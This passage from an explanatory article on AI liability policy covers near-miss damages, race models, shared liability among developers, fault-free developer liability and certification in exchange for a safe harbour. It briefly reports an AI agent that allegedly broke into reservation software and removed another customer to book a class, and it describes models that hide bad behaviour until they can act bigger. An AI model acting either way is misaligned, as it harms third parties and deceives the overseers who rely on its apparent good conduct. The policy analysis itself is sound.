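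Developers might also reduce near misses without making their models safer. Weil points out that a model that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something bigger. If training only taught a model to hide bad behaviour, its developer would have fewer near misses and pay lower damages, but the chance of a catastrophe could stay the same or rise. Regulators would have to look at how a developer had reduced its incidents, not just at how many it had.

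*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) offers one argument for charging companies for near misses instead of trusting them to learn from them. It models a race between two developers in which a catastrophe would ruin both, whoever caused it. Each developer compares going first with letting its rival go first. The catastrophe could happen either way, so it cancels out of the comparison, and each developer rushes for the prize however terrible the catastrophe would be. A smaller disaster doesn't slow the race in the model, because the winner still takes nearly everything. The race does slow if the developer that goes first faces a large enough cost that its rival doesn't share.

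In that model, the liability has to be at least twice each developer's loss from the catastrophe, which is more than a ruined company could pay. Near-miss damages would let courts collect some of it while the developer still had money. Real races are probably less extreme, since the second company to release a good model usually still finds customers.

### Make rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes instead that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the remainder, each in proportion to its own riskiness. Officials would estimate that riskiness from things like a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

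Suppose a $2tn developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $5tn of harm. It could pay at most $2tn, leaving its four rivals to cover the other $3tn. Their expected bill is $300m, or $75m each on average. This would give them good reason to check whether the developer was careful, and they understand the technology better than most officials. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits and share tools for controlling models. A developer has little reason to share such tools today, because it can't easily profit from them.

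Developers might take more risks if they knew their rivals would help to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay anything. Its shareholders would then lose as much as they would without the scheme. Another is to treat the rivals' payments as loans that the company has to repay.

Computing power and revenue are weak measures of riskiness because they reflect a developer's size, not how careful it is. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would still owe the same share. The money might also be unavailable when victims needed it. A catastrophe that ruined one AI company would probably frighten investors away from the rest, and rivals worth $3tn before it might be worth $1tn the day after.

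American nuclear operators have shared liability in a similar way since 1975. Each reactor's owner buys $500m of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every owner contributes up to about $158m per reactor. The operators' total liability is capped at roughly $16bn, which would pay for a serious accident but is only about 0.3 per cent of $5tn. Weil opposes such a cap for AI because it helps to compensate victims but does little to discourage the largest risks.

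### Liability when no human is clearly at fault

Insurance and shared liability have no effect unless somebody is liable. Axios describes an Australian who told an AI agent to find him a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the reservation software and took another customer off the list. The user had not asked the agent to do anything illegal, and the removed customer would struggle to show which precaution the developer had failed to take.

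Rhode Island's SB 358 would make the developer liable in cases like this. The bill also addresses the objection that a machine has no intentions, which many legal wrongs, such as fraud, require. Weil explains that if a court would infer an intention from a human's behaviour, it would presume the same intention in the AI system unless the developer proved otherwise.

Courts could do some of this without a new law. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, a judge should let the jury decide whether the developer was negligent, even if the victim has no other evidence of carelessness. The developer could still win by showing that it had been careful.

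The draft federal SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's comparison of the main bills. That would cover Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI for the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. Like SB 358, it would need a victim or an official willing to sue.

These changes would also make insurance work better. If an easier standard of proof raised victims' chance of collecting from 50 to 80 per cent, the insured company in the running example would buy the precaution.

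### Offer protection in exchange for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that developers certified as meeting a high standard of care get a safe harbour from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. For example, victims of a fraudster who used a certified developer's model could sue the fraudster but not the developer. Certification would be voluntary, and the government would license private bodies to provide it. Several bodies could compete with different methods, under rules to stop them from competing by being lenient.

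The safe harbour would not protect a developer whose own test went wrong, as happened at Hugging Face, since no customer was involved. It also would not block claims under consumer protection law, which the states are using against OpenAI.

Developers will accept certification in exchange for protection from liability only if they would otherwise face enough liability to make it worthwhile. Suppose certification costs $20m a year. A developer that expects to pay $5m a year in damages for misuse will stay out, but it would join if a stricter law raised that to $50m. A legislature that wants developers to volunteer for certification should therefore make them liable first, because if it abolishes liability for misuse, it has no protection left to offer. A developer that is nearly bankrupt has little to gain from protection, so the least careful companies might be the last to join.

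Victims of misuse would lose from this bargain, because they could no longer sue the only party with money. A compensation fund could make up for some of that loss. Since 1988, Americans injured by a routine vaccine have had to claim first from a public fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A similar charge on certified AI developers could compensate victims of fraud or hacking. The charge would have to rise with the number of successful claims involving each developer's models, because a flat charge would give developers no reason to prevent misuse.
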